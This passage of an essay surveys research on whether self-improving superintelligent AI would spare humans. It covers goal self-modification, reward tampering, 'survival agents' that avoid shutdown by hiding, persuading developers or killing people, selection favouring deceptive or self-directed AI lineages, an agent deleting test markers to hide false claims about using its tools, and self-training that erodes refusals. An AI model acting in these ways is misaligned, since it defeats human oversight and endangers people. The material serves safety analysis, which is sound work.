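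If Heylighen is right, Omohundro was wrong to expect self-improvement to remove an AI's inconsistencies, because an AI that merged all its values into one would become less able to cope with the world. An AI that kept its many values might still have reason to protect them, but it would have no single goal for which it could sacrifice everything else.

Heylighen's own chess example counts against him. Chess programs can't examine 10⁸⁸ sequences either, yet they beat every human player with winning as their only goal. They use rough estimates as shortcuts to decide which moves to examine. An AI can use many such shortcuts and still have a single final goal. Heylighen replies that these shortcuts usually work only in one field, but a language model already has shortcuts for thousands of fields, and further training could direct them towards a narrower aim. An AI trying to prevent interference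 could also start with the people who know how to switch it off, without needing a complete list of obstacles.

Heylighen also argues that AI lacks the drive to survive that natural selection gave to living things, and that language models are inactive between prompts. The second point fits chatbots better than agents that work for days and write their own next instructions. Even if he is right about current models, their values come from human writing, so his argument is a version of the hope that AIs will inherit some concern for people from their training. An AI could lose that concern in later rounds of self-improvement. Heylighen doubts that those rounds would achieve much, because an AI can't learn about the outside world just by working on itself.

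### A moral AI might not choose humans

If a superintelligence discovers moral truths and acts on them, people will survive only if those truths favour their survival. Dung concedes in a footnote that a morally adequate AI might cause human extinction if extinction were good, and adds that people probably ought not to resist it in that case.

Many people justify using animals by pointing to abilities that humans have and animals lack, such as reasoning, art or a richer emotional life. An AI could create minds that surpass humans in all these respects, and by the same reasoning those minds would have a stronger claim to the Earth than we do. They might also need less energy. If the AI could run a happier and more creative mind on 10 watts, a tenth of what a human body needs, the energy that eight billion human bodies use would support 80 billion such minds. The AI might regard every year of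 delay in creating them as a terrible loss.

Counting all minds above a certain level equally would avoid this conclusion, because each human would then be worth as much as any mind the AI could build. But an AI that wanted as many valuable lives as possible could fill the world with minds just above the threshold, and humans would be an inefficient use of the space. It would also have to decide whether a mind that splits into a thousand copies has become a thousand times more important.

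An AI that cared above all about preventing suffering could be more dangerous still. If it cared about nothing else, painlessly ending all life would be the surest way to achieve its goal. An AI with a less extreme view might give animal suffering the same weight as ours and find that humans cause a great deal of it. It could respond by closing livestock farms, without killing anyone.

Other moral theories would protect people much better. If it is wrong to kill someone even for a larger benefit, an AI that knew this would leave us alone and build its superior minds elsewhere. Most people believe something like this. But anyone who relies on moral convergence has to expect a superintelligence to agree with most people on this point, even though it may correct them on many others.

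Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also point out that philosophers dispute whether intelligent beings would converge on the same moral insights. The argument therefore has at least four uncertain steps: there must be moral truths, the AI must find them, it must act on them, and they must favour keeping humans alive. If each step had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would have about a 41% chance of being true together.

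Even then, an AI could become able to kill everyone long before it had settled the hardest questions in ethics. Its moral uncertainty would give it a reason to wait only if it already wanted to do what was right, and an AI that wanted only to make paperclips would have no such reason.

### Menezes's sliding blocks

Telmo Menezes, a researcher in Berlin, expects a different change of goals. Menezes (2016), in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, uses the children's puzzle in which eight numbered tiles slide around a grid of nine squares until they are in order. The AI's utility function gives it the following score for each arrangement of the tiles, where *n* is the number of moves so far:

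100 − *n* if the tiles are in order, and −*n* if they are not

In his example, the AI can put the tiles in order in two moves, so the highest score it can reach is 98. Menezes then lets it change its utility function as one of its moves, so it can give every arrangement an infinite score. No solution to the puzzle can beat that, so the AI makes that change and does nothing more.

Developers could try to stop the AI from changing its utility function. Menezes thinks this must eventually fail, because a superintelligence can by definition find methods no human would think of. It might edit its own program or persuade an engineer to do it. He concludes that every superintelligence people design will end up inactive, whatever its original purpose. If so, inactivity would be a convergent outcome, and the Earth would be safe from any AI that had become inactive.

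Menezes makes an exception for AIs that evolve. Nobody writes a utility function for a species, but its members behave as if they wanted to persist because the lines that didn't persist have died out. An AI that made itself permanently content would leave no descendants, and others that kept working would take its place. He therefore expects evolved superintelligences to put their own survival above everything else and to replace humans as the dominant intelligence.

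A designed AI could also start an evolutionary process before it learned to rewrite its own goals, and better protection of its utility function would give it more time to do so. Menezes therefore concludes that stronger protection makes a designed superintelligence more dangerous. He also accepts that the usual dangers apply to any AI that is more intelligent than people but not yet intelligent enough to defeat the protection. Such an AI could kill everyone years before it became inactive.

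### Judging the future by present goals

Menezes compares 98 with infinity, but the two scores come from different rules. Under the original rule, an AI that uses its first move to change the rule and then stops gets −1, because it has made one move and the tiles are still out of order. An AI that cares about the original rule will solve the puzzle. An AI will change the rule only if it cares about getting a high score under whatever rule it has at the time.

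Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this distinction into a theorem. Their agent acts in a series of steps. At each step its utility function gives it a score *r* between 0 and 1, and the agent values its future as

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …

where γ is a discount factor, like δ in Thompson's games. At any step it may also rewrite its utility function or its *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions.

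They distinguish three kinds of agent. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that time. An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but doesn't realise that rewriting itself will change how it behaves. A *realistic* agent also uses its current function, but correctly predicts how its rewritten self will behave.

Their example is an AI that plays chess through a text interface. Because of a bug, it can type a command that permanently sets its utility to 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ is 0.9, that the AI averages 0.6 per step by playing well, and that it would average 0.05 if it stopped caring about chess. Ignoring the step on which it types the command, the three agents calculate as follows.

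| Agent | Value of keeping its goal | Value of rewriting its goal | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Rewrites it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best possible policy, every policy it later adopts will also choose the best actions by its original goal. Switching to a policy that would choose worse actions in some situation that might arise has a lower expected value than keeping the present one, so an agent that always makes the best choice wouldn't switch. It can still make harmless changes, such as rewriting its code to run faster.

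The theorem supports Omohundro's claim about goal preservation, but only for agents that use their present goals to judge the results of rewriting themselves. Everitt and colleagues also assume that the agent knows exactly what each modification will do. A real AI won't know this, so it could still lose its goals by mistake.

The result is also a problem for moral convergence. A realistic agent will refuse to become more moral if that would make it worse at pursuing what it wants now. Petersen's hope depends on AIs that learn their goals, but Everitt and colleagues note that if learning changes an agent's utility function, a realistic agent will want to modify itself so that it no longer learns. Developers could avoid this by giving the AI a fixed goal of finding out what is right and doing it, but they would then have solved much of the alignment problem themselves.

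### Contentment needs protection

Menezes's argument still has some force for two kinds of AI. The first is the hedonistic agent, which is built to maximise its score at each moment and so has an incentive to rewrite the scoring rule. Everitt and colleagues warn that developers could build one by accident, because many AI systems learn from rewards. The second is an AI whose goal is the reward signal itself. The theorem doesn't rule out such an AI keeping its goal and tampering with the source of the signal, for instance by altering the chess program so that it reports a win after every move.

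Neither of these AIs would necessarily be harmless. After the chess AI sets its utility to 1, it still has to stop anyone from changing it back. Everitt and colleagues call the worst case a *survival agent*, which seeks only to keep existing so that it can keep its score, and they compare it to a computer virus that is hard to remove. They say a contented AI might instead be indifferent to being switched off, but they don't work out when each outcome would happen.

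Much depends on how the AI counts. If its new rule gives an infinite score to every state of the world, including those in which it no longer exists, it has no reason to defend itself. It has no reason to stop what it was doing either, since every action is equally good. If it instead collects a score of 1 at every step while it is running, it loses all future points when someone switches it off. With a chance *h* of this happening at each step, its future is worth

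1/(1 − γ(1 − *h*))

The table shows the result for a patient AI with γ = 0.99.

| Chance of shutdown per step | Value of the AI's future |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 50 |
| 0.1% | 91 |
| 0.01% | 99 |
| 0 | 100 |

A contented AI that reduces its risk of being switched off from 1% to 0.1% almost doubles the value of its future. People are the most likely to switch it off, so it could reduce the risk by killing them, but also by hiding or by persuading its developers that it was useful. Once it was fairly safe, further protection would add little, but it would have nothing else to spend resources on. It could put everything into spare computers, power stations and guards, whereas an AI that makes paperclips has to divide its metal between paperclips and defences.

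Current systems already show that an AI pursuing reward can be very active. Rendall and colleagues argue that AIs knowingly break rules to obtain reward, citing investigations of the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The game-playing AIs that moved in circles were harmless, but they also never stopped moving.

If an AI did become inactive, people would be safe only from that AI. As with Yudkowsky's AI in the woods, its developers would build another, and they would keep and copy only the versions that went on working. By Menezes's own account, this kind of selection is how minds come to put their survival first.

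## The case that selection among self-designing AIs favours helping humans

Menezes expected selection to produce AIs that put their own survival first. But an AI that can't multiply without people may survive best by being useful to them. Helpful behaviour could then spread among AIs that have no concern for people, just as sweet fruit spread among plants because the animals that ate it carried the seeds away.

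Recursive self-improvement lets selection act over many generations. Suppose two models each design their own next version, and customers tend to prefer one model's versions. If companies run twice as many successors for each copy in that model's line as for each copy in the other's, its descendants will outnumber the other's by 1,024 to one after ten generations, even if neither model wants descendants.

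Traits that harm people could spread in the same way. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks examined how competition among AI developers can favour systems that preserve themselves and acquire resources. Two mathematical models from 2026 help work out when selection would instead favour helping people.

### People choose, but only from what AIs design

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Kenneth Harris of University College London notes that mutations in DNA are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI may design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris therefore represents AI evolution as a tree that keeps branching and never returns to an earlier program.

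In this model, Qₙₘ is the probability that program *m* designs program *n* as its successor, which depends only on how *m* works. The *fitness* fₘ is the amount of computing power that people give to *m*'s successors. If yₘ(t) is the quantity of program *m* running in generation *t*, then

yₙ(t + 1) = Σₘ Qₙₘ fₘ yₘ(t)

People control f but not Q. They can refuse to run a design, but they can't make an AI propose a better one.

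A theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher implies that the average fitness of living things never falls as long as there is no mutation. Harris shows that self-designing AIs have no such guarantee. If every program designs only one successor, and each successor is a little worse than its maker, fitness keeps falling and people have no better program to choose.

An AI's long-run success depends on how fast its whole line of descendants grows. Suppose AIs A and B each start with one copy. A triples its numbers in the first generation, but its descendants then grow by only 50% per generation. B's numbers stay the same in the first generation, but its descendants then double every time. After five generations B's line has 16 copies to A's 15 or so, and after twenty it is almost 80 times as large. An AI that treats people well but designs successors that people shut down will therefore have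 few descendants in the long run.

Harris proves that fitness rises to the highest level the AIs can reach if two conditions hold. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every AI must have at least some fixed chance η of producing a *locked* copy, which has the same fitness and only copies itself. If the limit is a growth factor of 2 per generation and η is 10%, the unlocked AIs lose at least a tenth of their offspring to locked lines, so their numbers can grow by a factor of at most 1.8. A locked line with a factor of 1.95 will outgrow them.

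Almost all the AIs then end up as locked copies that no longer improve, so recursive self-improvement mostly stops. Without locking, average fitness can keep rising and falling. High average fitness may not make people safe either. Harris points out that if a single badly misaligned program can cause a catastrophe, a population with high average fitness can still contain that program.

### Usefulness and deception

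Usefulness and deception evolve together in this model because people can also reward the wrong AIs. Harris proves that the fitness gains from both rise to their maximum if an AI's fitness is the sum of the two gains, its successors inherit the two independently, and the conditions for locking hold. For example, if usefulness can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.5, AIs with a total fitness close to 2 outgrow all the others, and these AIs are about as deceptive as they can be.

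Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined task, instead of human judgement. AIs could still exploit flaws in the test, but they would gain nothing by fooling a person. However, nobody has an objective test of whether an AI would spare humanity once it could do without people, and a realistic version of that test could be run only once.

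*Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports a similar danger. Most of its simulated alignment strategies produced deceptive models that scored highly but had little true value. Safe alignment was possible when evaluators kept improving and the tests adapted.

Harris's model leaves out how AIs might communicate with each other or respond to what people do. It also doesn't apply after people lose control of computing power, because it defines fitness by what people choose to run.

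### Helping people as insurance

Lo and Zhao's model for testing Butler's conjecture does cover that case. They ask when an AI would multiply faster by helping people, even if nobody could order it to.

In the model, a *lineage* is a line of AI systems with the same inherited behaviour, which may also share weights and infrastructure. It consists of *instances*, each a fixed amount of computing power that can run one copy of a standard AI model. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting three months to a year. In each generation, an *aligned* instance spends part of its resources on a service to people, such as public health work, while a *self-directed* instance spends all of its resources on making more copies. Both terms describe only behaviour, so an aligned instance may have any goal.

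Helping humans looks like a losing strategy, since the helper makes fewer copies of itself. A healthier and richer humanity could do more for AIs, but every lineage would gain from that, including those that contributed nothing. To outgrow their rivals, helpful lineages need a benefit that the others don't get.

Lo and Zhao find that shared failures can make selection favour helping humans. The instances of a lineage have the same weaknesses, so a flaw in their weights, an energy shortage or a coordinated shutdown can stop all of them at once. A lineage that helps people makes fewer copies in normal times, but if people prefer to repair the instances that have helped them, it also loses fewer in a disaster.

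In a simplified example, a self-directed instance leaves 2 copies in a normal generation and an aligned one leaves 1. Each generation has a 10% chance of a shared failure, after which people restore 1 copy of every aligned instance and let the self-directed ones disappear. Instances act independently, so a lineage can contain both kinds. The table shows how lineages with different mixtures grow, starting from one unit of computing power.

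| Aligned share | Growth factor, normal generation | Growth factor, shared failure | Average growth factor | Size after ten generations with one failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 2.0 | 0 | 1.80 | 0 |
| 10% | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.72 | 32 |
| 20% | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.64 | 40 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.40 | 19 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 |

The entirely self-directed lineage has the highest average, but the first failure wipes it out. Because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, selection favours the lineage with the highest average *logarithm* of growth. If *f* is the aligned share, this average is

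0.1 log *f* + 0.9 log(2 − *f*)

It is largest where 0.1/*f* = 0.9/(2 − *f*), which gives *f* = 0.2. Selection therefore favours 20% alignment.

Lo and Zhao's general formula gives the same answer. Let *p* be the chance of a shared failure and *c* the fraction of its copies that an instance gives up by helping. If people repair only aligned instances and AIs can't repair themselves, the favoured share is *p*/*c*, capped at 100%. Here it is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. When failures are rare and helping takes a lot of resources, selection favours little helping.

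People will also make mistakes about which instances helped them. Suppose they restore an aligned instance with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*. When *s* is 90%, the favoured share in the example drops from 20% to about 9%. When *s* is below about 85%, selection favours no alignment, because self-directed instances get too much of the help without helping people in return.

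Rewards in normal times can have a much larger effect than repairs. People can give helpful AIs extra money, data or hardware, and if this makes up for everything the AIs lose by helping, selection favours complete alignment. Paying customers already do something like this, but they pay for what is useful to them, so a lineage that made money for its owner by harming others could earn the same reward.

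### How the insurance loses its value

Suppose the lineage learns to restore its own instances at *h* copies each. In the model of Lo and Zhao, self-repair works for every instance, so after a failure an aligned instance leaves 1 + *h* copies and a self-directed one leaves *h*. The favoured aligned share in the example becomes

0.2 − 0.9*h*

and reaches zero when *h* is about 0.22. If self-repair worked only for self-directed instances, while aligned ones still came back at exactly 1 copy, the limit would be about 0.18. Either way, selection stops favouring help long before AIs can repair themselves as well as people can. An automatic backup system might be enough after a software failure, though it couldn't replace a burnt-out chip.

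The threshold is far lower if all instances of a lineage act alike, as copies of one model might. Such a lineage can't protect itself by mixing aligned and unaligned instances, so selection favours either complete alignment or none. By Lo and Zhao's formula for this case, with the numbers in the example, selection favours complete alignment only while *h* is below 1/511, or about 0.002. A lineage that could restore one instance in 500 would therefore do better to help nobody.

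AIs might have to give up resources to become able to repair themselves. In the example, an instance that spends half its resources on helping people gets one copy back after a failure. If spending the same resources on backups and repair robots would restore more than one copy, selection switches abruptly from favouring 20% alignment to favouring none. The lineage still spends 10% of its resources on insurance, but all of it goes to repairing itself.

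Even without new technology, human help can become too small for selection to favour alignment if the AIs multiply. Suppose people can restore only a fixed number of instances, and a lineage can restore 0.05 copies per instance by itself. At first, selection favours an aligned share of 15.5%. If the AIs then become five times as numerous, people can offer each aligned instance only a fifth of a copy. The lineage's own repairs now equal a quarter of what people offer, which is above the 22% limit, so selection favours no alignment. A software patch is an exception, because one patch can repair any number of copies.

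Somebody also has to find out which AIs really help, which takes time and money. People who leave the judging to others may benefit from helpful AI just as much. In the example, if some people judge perfectly and the rest repair AIs at random, selection favours any alignment only when more than 69% of people do the judging.

Lo and Zhao treat this as natural selection among humans, in which people who avoid judging have more descendants. If everyone shares the benefits equally, the judges eventually disappear. If the judges get some extra benefit, judging can spread, but only once enough people already do it. Human evolution is probably too slow to matter, since one human generation lasts as long as 25 to 120 AI generations. But companies and customers have the same reason to leave the judging to others, and they can change their behaviour within a year.

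### Some alignment may be too little for survival

AIs can go on helping people to some extent and still drive them to extinction. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned instances increase human population growth, that self-directed instances reduce it, and that both effects become stronger as AIs outnumber people. Let *b* be the benefit from one aligned instance and *d* the damage from one self-directed instance. If the influence of AIs can grow without limit, people survive in the long run only if the aligned share is above

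*d*/(*b* + *d*)

If the benefit equals the damage, more than half the instances must be aligned, so the 20% in the example is far too low. The table shows how much larger the benefit must be when a lineage can partly repair itself.

| Copies restored by self-repair | Aligned share that selection favours | How large *b* must be for humans to survive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 15.5% | More than 5.5 times *d* |
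| 0.1 | 11% | More than 8.1 times *d* |
| 0.2 | 2% | More than 49 times *d* |
| 0.25 | 0% | No amount is enough |

In the third row, selection keeps 2% of the instances aligned indefinitely, so some AIs would always help people. People would still die out unless each aligned instance did enough good to outweigh the harm done by 49 others. Finding lasting, genuine help in a survey of AI behaviour would therefore not show that people were safe.

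AIs that depend on people for *all* repairs are an exception, because in this model they can't drive humans to extinction even if they help very little. As the human population shrinks, people repair fewer AIs, so failures reduce the number of AIs and the harm they do. The two populations may then recover, stabilise or keep rising and falling. Butler's idea that dependence protects people is therefore correct as far as extinction goes, but the AIs may treat people badly throughout, and the protection is no longer certain once AIs can repair themselves.

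When AIs depend partly on humans, luck can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations in which a larger human population could do more repairs. The simulations started from the same conditions and differed only in when failures occurred. In 52% of them, the share of aligned AIs that selection favoured rose above the level people needed within ten human generations. In one of these, AIs suffered five shared failures during the first human generation. In another simulation, they suffered only one, multiplied faster, and outnumbered people before the human population had grown enough to make helping worthwhile. Early AI disasters can therefore improve people's chances, at least in a model where the disasters don't harm people directly.

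Lo and Zhao also tried 400,000 combinations of values for the chance of failure, the resources that helping takes, the accuracy of human judgement and the aligned share that people need to survive. They assumed no self-repair and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations, but enough for human survival in only 2.4%.

These percentages aren't forecasts, because the ranges are illustrative and nobody has a record of such failures from which to estimate *p*, but the differences between cases are more useful. Rewards during normal times, worth 20% of an instance's usual output, raised the figure from 2.4% to 36.4%. Without those rewards, self-repair at a tenth of human capacity left no alignment in 95% of the combinations. People using selection to protect themselves would therefore do better to reward helpful AIs all the time than to wait for a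 disaster and choose which to repair.

### Control and gradual disempowerment

As long as people control most computers, they can also stop AIs that harm them from multiplying. Lo and Zhao represent this as a penalty that removes a fraction of the copies of any instance that people judge to be self-directed. In their example, helping reduces an instance's copies by 10%, pretending to help by 15%, and escaping to computers outside human control by 20%. People misjudge instances 10% of the time.

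Honest help is the best strategy in this example only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. With a weaker penalty, open selfishness does better. With a penalty of 90%, an honest instance keeps only 82% of its copies on average, because the judges sometimes punish it by mistake. An instance that pretends to help keeps 85%. Very harsh punishment therefore favours deception, even if no AI plans to deceive anyone.

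Control may also have no lasting effect. Suppose control produces a population of helpful AIs and then ends, people then repair AIs whether or not they help, and helping reduces the number of copies an instance makes by 5%. The ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances would fall to about 8% of its initial value after 50 AI generations, which could fit into a single human generation.

People may lose control without deciding to give it up. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how increasing reliance on AI may slowly erode human influence. Lo and Zhao reach a similar result through selection among people. Suppose people who can still manage without AI have 30% fewer children in normal times, but are the only ones to have any when AI fails. If AI has a 10% chance of failing in each human generation, selection favours a population in which a third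 of people stay independent.

In the model, the penalty that people can impose on AIs is proportional to this independent share. With one set of parameter values that Lo and Zhao use, 40% of people must be independent for honest help to do better than selfishness, so a third is too few. More reliable AI makes this worse, because rarer failures give people less reason to keep their own skills. This supports the concern of Kulveit and his colleagues, and suggests more specifically that human control could weaken because AI works well.

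The newer models also confirm part of Hendrycks's argument. When people help all AIs equally, an AI that spends resources on helping people gets nothing extra in return and multiplies more slowly, so selection favours selfish AIs. Competition can also spread deception. But the models qualify the claim in his title that selection favours AIs over humans. Selection can favour AIs that benefit people if people reward them accurately and AIs still need what people offer.

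The case for survival therefore meets the requirement that nobody has to make the AI care about people, since an AI could gain copies by helping them whether its goal was to prove theorems or to make paperclips. It has much more trouble meeting the requirement that the protection last through many rounds of improvement, because self-repair is one of the abilities an AI would have most reason to improve.

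### When AIs direct their own evolution

The protection could disappear quickly or slowly, depending on how successors acquire new behaviour. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways AIs could adapt to a changed environment. In its model, one of two actions succeeds in each generation, and a lineage grows fastest if the share of its members choosing an action matches the chance that this action succeeds. One action's chance of success then changes from 40% to 60%, when only one AI in 10,000 already behaves in the new best way.

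Under *Darwinian* evolution, each lineage keeps its behaviour, so the few well-adapted AIs have to multiply until they replace the rest. Under *Lamarckian* evolution, AIs also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the example, each generation's learning closes 10% of the remaining gap between their behaviour and the best behaviour. Under *agent-directed* evolution, an AI first tries variants of itself, keeps the best and then learns. In the example, each variant closes a random part of the gap, up to half.

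The table shows how long the population takes to recover 99% of the growth it loses by behaving in the wrong way. The times in years again assume that a generation lasts three months to a year.

| Type of evolution | Generations | Years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Darwinian | 145 | 36–145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 | 5.5–22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 | 1.6–6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 | 1.0–3.9 |

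In this example, Lamarckian evolution is faster than Darwinian evolution in the long run only if learning closes more than about 7.8% of the gap per generation. Agent-directed evolution is always faster than Lamarckian evolution in the long run, because it adds a search for better variants to the same learning.

The difference matters because the model of human and AI populations uses Darwinian selection, which can be slow. In three simulated cases where people repaired AIs selectively after control had ended, Lo and Zhao found that the aligned share took a median of 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations, to approach its long-run level. For most of that time, people might mistake a temporary state for a stable one. Self-designing AIs could reach the same level much sooner. Their helpful behaviour might disappear within a few years if they no longer needed human repairs,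 but they could become helpful just as fast if people improved the rewards.

Faster adaptation is useful to people only if the AIs adapt towards the right target. Lo and Zhao show that when the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour, extra search makes a lineage reach that behaviour sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving. They cite an agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that rewrites its own code. The agent was supposed to stop falsely claiming that it had used its tools, but it got a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect such claims.

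Natural selection can eventually correct this kind of mistake if another lineage has the better behaviour and outgrows the misled one. The correction is slowest when the two behaviours are almost equally successful. Selection also favours whatever multiplies fastest, which may not be what people wanted from the evaluator.

An AI that directs its own evolution might also foresee which behaviour selection will favour. It could help people while it needed their repairs, meanwhile learn to repair itself, and design successors that stopped helping when the repairs no longer mattered. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that more capable systems might anticipate selection in this way or influence the institutions that judge them, but their model doesn't include such planning. An AI with a goal to preserve might help people for years as a strategy, intending all along to stop.

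## What AIs pass on to their successors, and how long they need people

Most of the arguments for survival depend on whether concern for people carries over from one generation of AI to the next, on how long self-improving AI will need human labour, or on both. Researchers have begun to collect evidence on these questions, but nearly all of it comes from small models or single steps of self-improvement.

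### Traits hidden in numbers

A model can pick up a trait from another model through data that seem unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues (2025) described this as *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in small open-weight models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a "student" on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. The researchers then asked the student 50 questions, such as what its favourite animal was, and collected 100 answers to each.

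In one case, the student model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training and 50.4% afterwards. Companies often train new models partly on text that older ones produced, so a slight concern for people might pass from one generation to the next in the same way without anyone intending it, and so could indifference or spite.

The channel is fragile, however. Cloud and colleagues found that it depended on the teacher and student sharing a base model, so an AI that designed its successor from scratch would probably break it. Nief and colleagues found that it also depended on how the student was trained. They used *LoRA*, a method that saves computing resources by leaving a model's original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. The students' preference for wolves was strongest with a medium-sized addition and almost disappeared with the largest. It vanished when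 all the weights were trained instead.

How often students mentioned wolves also depended on the wording around the question. Students trained under a prompt calling them ChatGPT did so in up to 97.9% of answers when the same prompt was present, but in about 1% when the prompt called them Qwen. A concern for people that varied this much with the prompt would be of little use.

Cloud and colleagues did find the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, whose fine-tuning procedure is not public, so it may be more reliable in some commercial systems. Both groups were also studying a hidden channel, and a student can learn kindness much more directly from text in which the teacher is openly kind. But the experiments had one teacher and one student, and neither group had the student teach a third model to measure how much of the trait remained.

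### Caution that wears off

Self-improving agents are closer to a series of generations, and the results are worse. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested Absolute-Zero, a method in which a single model writes coding problems and learns by solving them. They ran it for 200 steps on two models with 7 billion parameters and measured every ten steps how often the model responded safely to harmful requests. The share of safe responses drifted downwards throughout the run. In a separate comparison, every model was less safe after training on its own data, including one with 70 billion parameters.

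An agent that operates a computer showed the same loss. After it trained itself, it carried out harmful instructions it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

When Christiano defended the idea of slight kindness, he thought that training would remove an AI's kindness only if being kind made it perform worse. But coding practice presumably contains few harmful requests, so a habit of refusing them wouldn't have hurt the model's performance, and the habit still faded. Training may therefore remove a trait just by not reinforcing it.

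An agent can also lose its caution without any change to its weights. Shao and colleagues had an agent built on Qwen3-Coder, a 480-billion-parameter model, work through three rounds of programming tasks and write down the strategies it learned. They then gave it those notes and asked it to write harmful code.

| | Before | With its own notes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused the harmful request | 99.4% | 54.4% |
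| Produced the harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% |

In another test, they gave leading models a record of past cases with customers' ratings. One medical agent had apparently learned that reassurance earned good ratings, and told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the models that followed the ratings against the interests of users or the models' operators in more than 60% of cases.

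These results don't show that an AI would lose a real concern for people. Refusing requests is a habit that developers add late in training, and an AI might lose it while keeping some deeper preference. Some of the small models were also base models, which have had little safety training to lose. The 200 training steps were small updates to one model rather than 200 successors. Still, they are the closest anyone has come to measuring a long series of successors, and the trend is toward less safe behavior.

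### AIs that repair other AIs

A lineage that lost a trait could get it back if somebody noticed the loss. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents can make such repairs. Their agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked separately on ten faults, including deception, power seeking and flattering agreement with the user. For each fault, five agents read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small model with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents couldn't copy good behaviour from themselves or from any stronger model, and they never saw the test questions.

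The best methods reduced all ten faults on a test that the agents hadn't optimised for. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. Agents that optimised for a single test found methods that didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, covering seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea every time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents, because an agent's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts and the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they worked.

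This result is encouraging for people who hope to maintain concern for humans over many generations, but it covers only one round of repair, on models far weaker than the repairer. In recursive self-improvement, the successor is stronger than the repairer and might hide its faults. A repairer can also restore only what it can measure, and while there are public tests for deception and flattery, there are none for willingness to spare humanity. Even with such a test, the repairer would have to be motivated to restore that willingness.

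### How reliable inheritance would have to be

None of these studies estimates the chance that a generation of AI would lose its concern for people, but small chances add up over generations, as they do over many small improvements. The table shows how small the chance would have to be for the concern to have a 90% chance of lasting, assuming each generation has the same, independent chance of losing it.

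| Number of generations | Largest acceptable chance of loss per generation |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 in 95 |
| 50 | 1 in 475 |
| 100 | 1 in 950 |

To be 95% confident that the chance of loss at each handover is below 1 in 475, an experimenter would have to observe about 1,400 handovers without a loss. If each handover means training a full-sized model, nobody will run that many soon.

If a generation of AIs loses its concern for people, repairing that concern in the next generation may come too late. Suppose a generation has a 5% chance of losing the concern, and a generation without it has a 20% chance of passing on a repaired version. In the long run, 80% of generations will care about people. But the chance that fifty generations in a row care is still 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and a single indifferent generation could end human survival if it had the power to act. Repair helps most if it happens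 before anybody puts the new system in charge of anything.

AI generations may also be short. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If each model counts as a generation, that rate is about nine generations a year.

### What follows if concern lasts, or fades

If concern for humans passed from each AI to its successors, that would help Christiano's and Greenblatt's arguments most. Both require the AI that finally decides what to do with the Earth to have inherited something that a much earlier AI picked up from human writing. It would also help Matolcsi's plan, which requires a promise to bind every later version of the AI.

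If AIs could reliably pass their goals on to their successors, Salib's argument would fail, because an AI that can trust its successors has little reason to avoid self-improvement. An AI indifferent to human survival would also pass on that indifference, which counts against the view that greater intelligence will improve an AI's goals.

If concern for people fades, the hope based on slight kindness is much weaker, because an AI that has lost a preference has no reason to want it back. Several other arguments are barely affected, because they rely on practical reasons to spare people that each generation can rediscover. An AI that needs people to run its power stations, or suspects that simulators are watching, can work out such a reason even if its maker passed on no feeling about people. The argument from selection is partly affected. It needs helpful behaviour to be heritable, but it can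 still hold despite some fading if people keep rewarding the AIs that still help.

The fading of values across successors strengthens Salib's argument only if an AI's main goals fade along with its concern for people. The self-training experiments suggest instead that agents get better at their tasks while losing their caution. An AI in that position would see its successors still pursuing the goal it cared most about, so it would keep building them.

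### How much of the research still needs people

Designing the next model is the human labour that AIs seem closest to replacing. Anthropic's figure of 26% uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from work without AI to work with no human in the loop. Claude "leads" a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work, and that Anthropic found no measured part in which it is fully autonomous.

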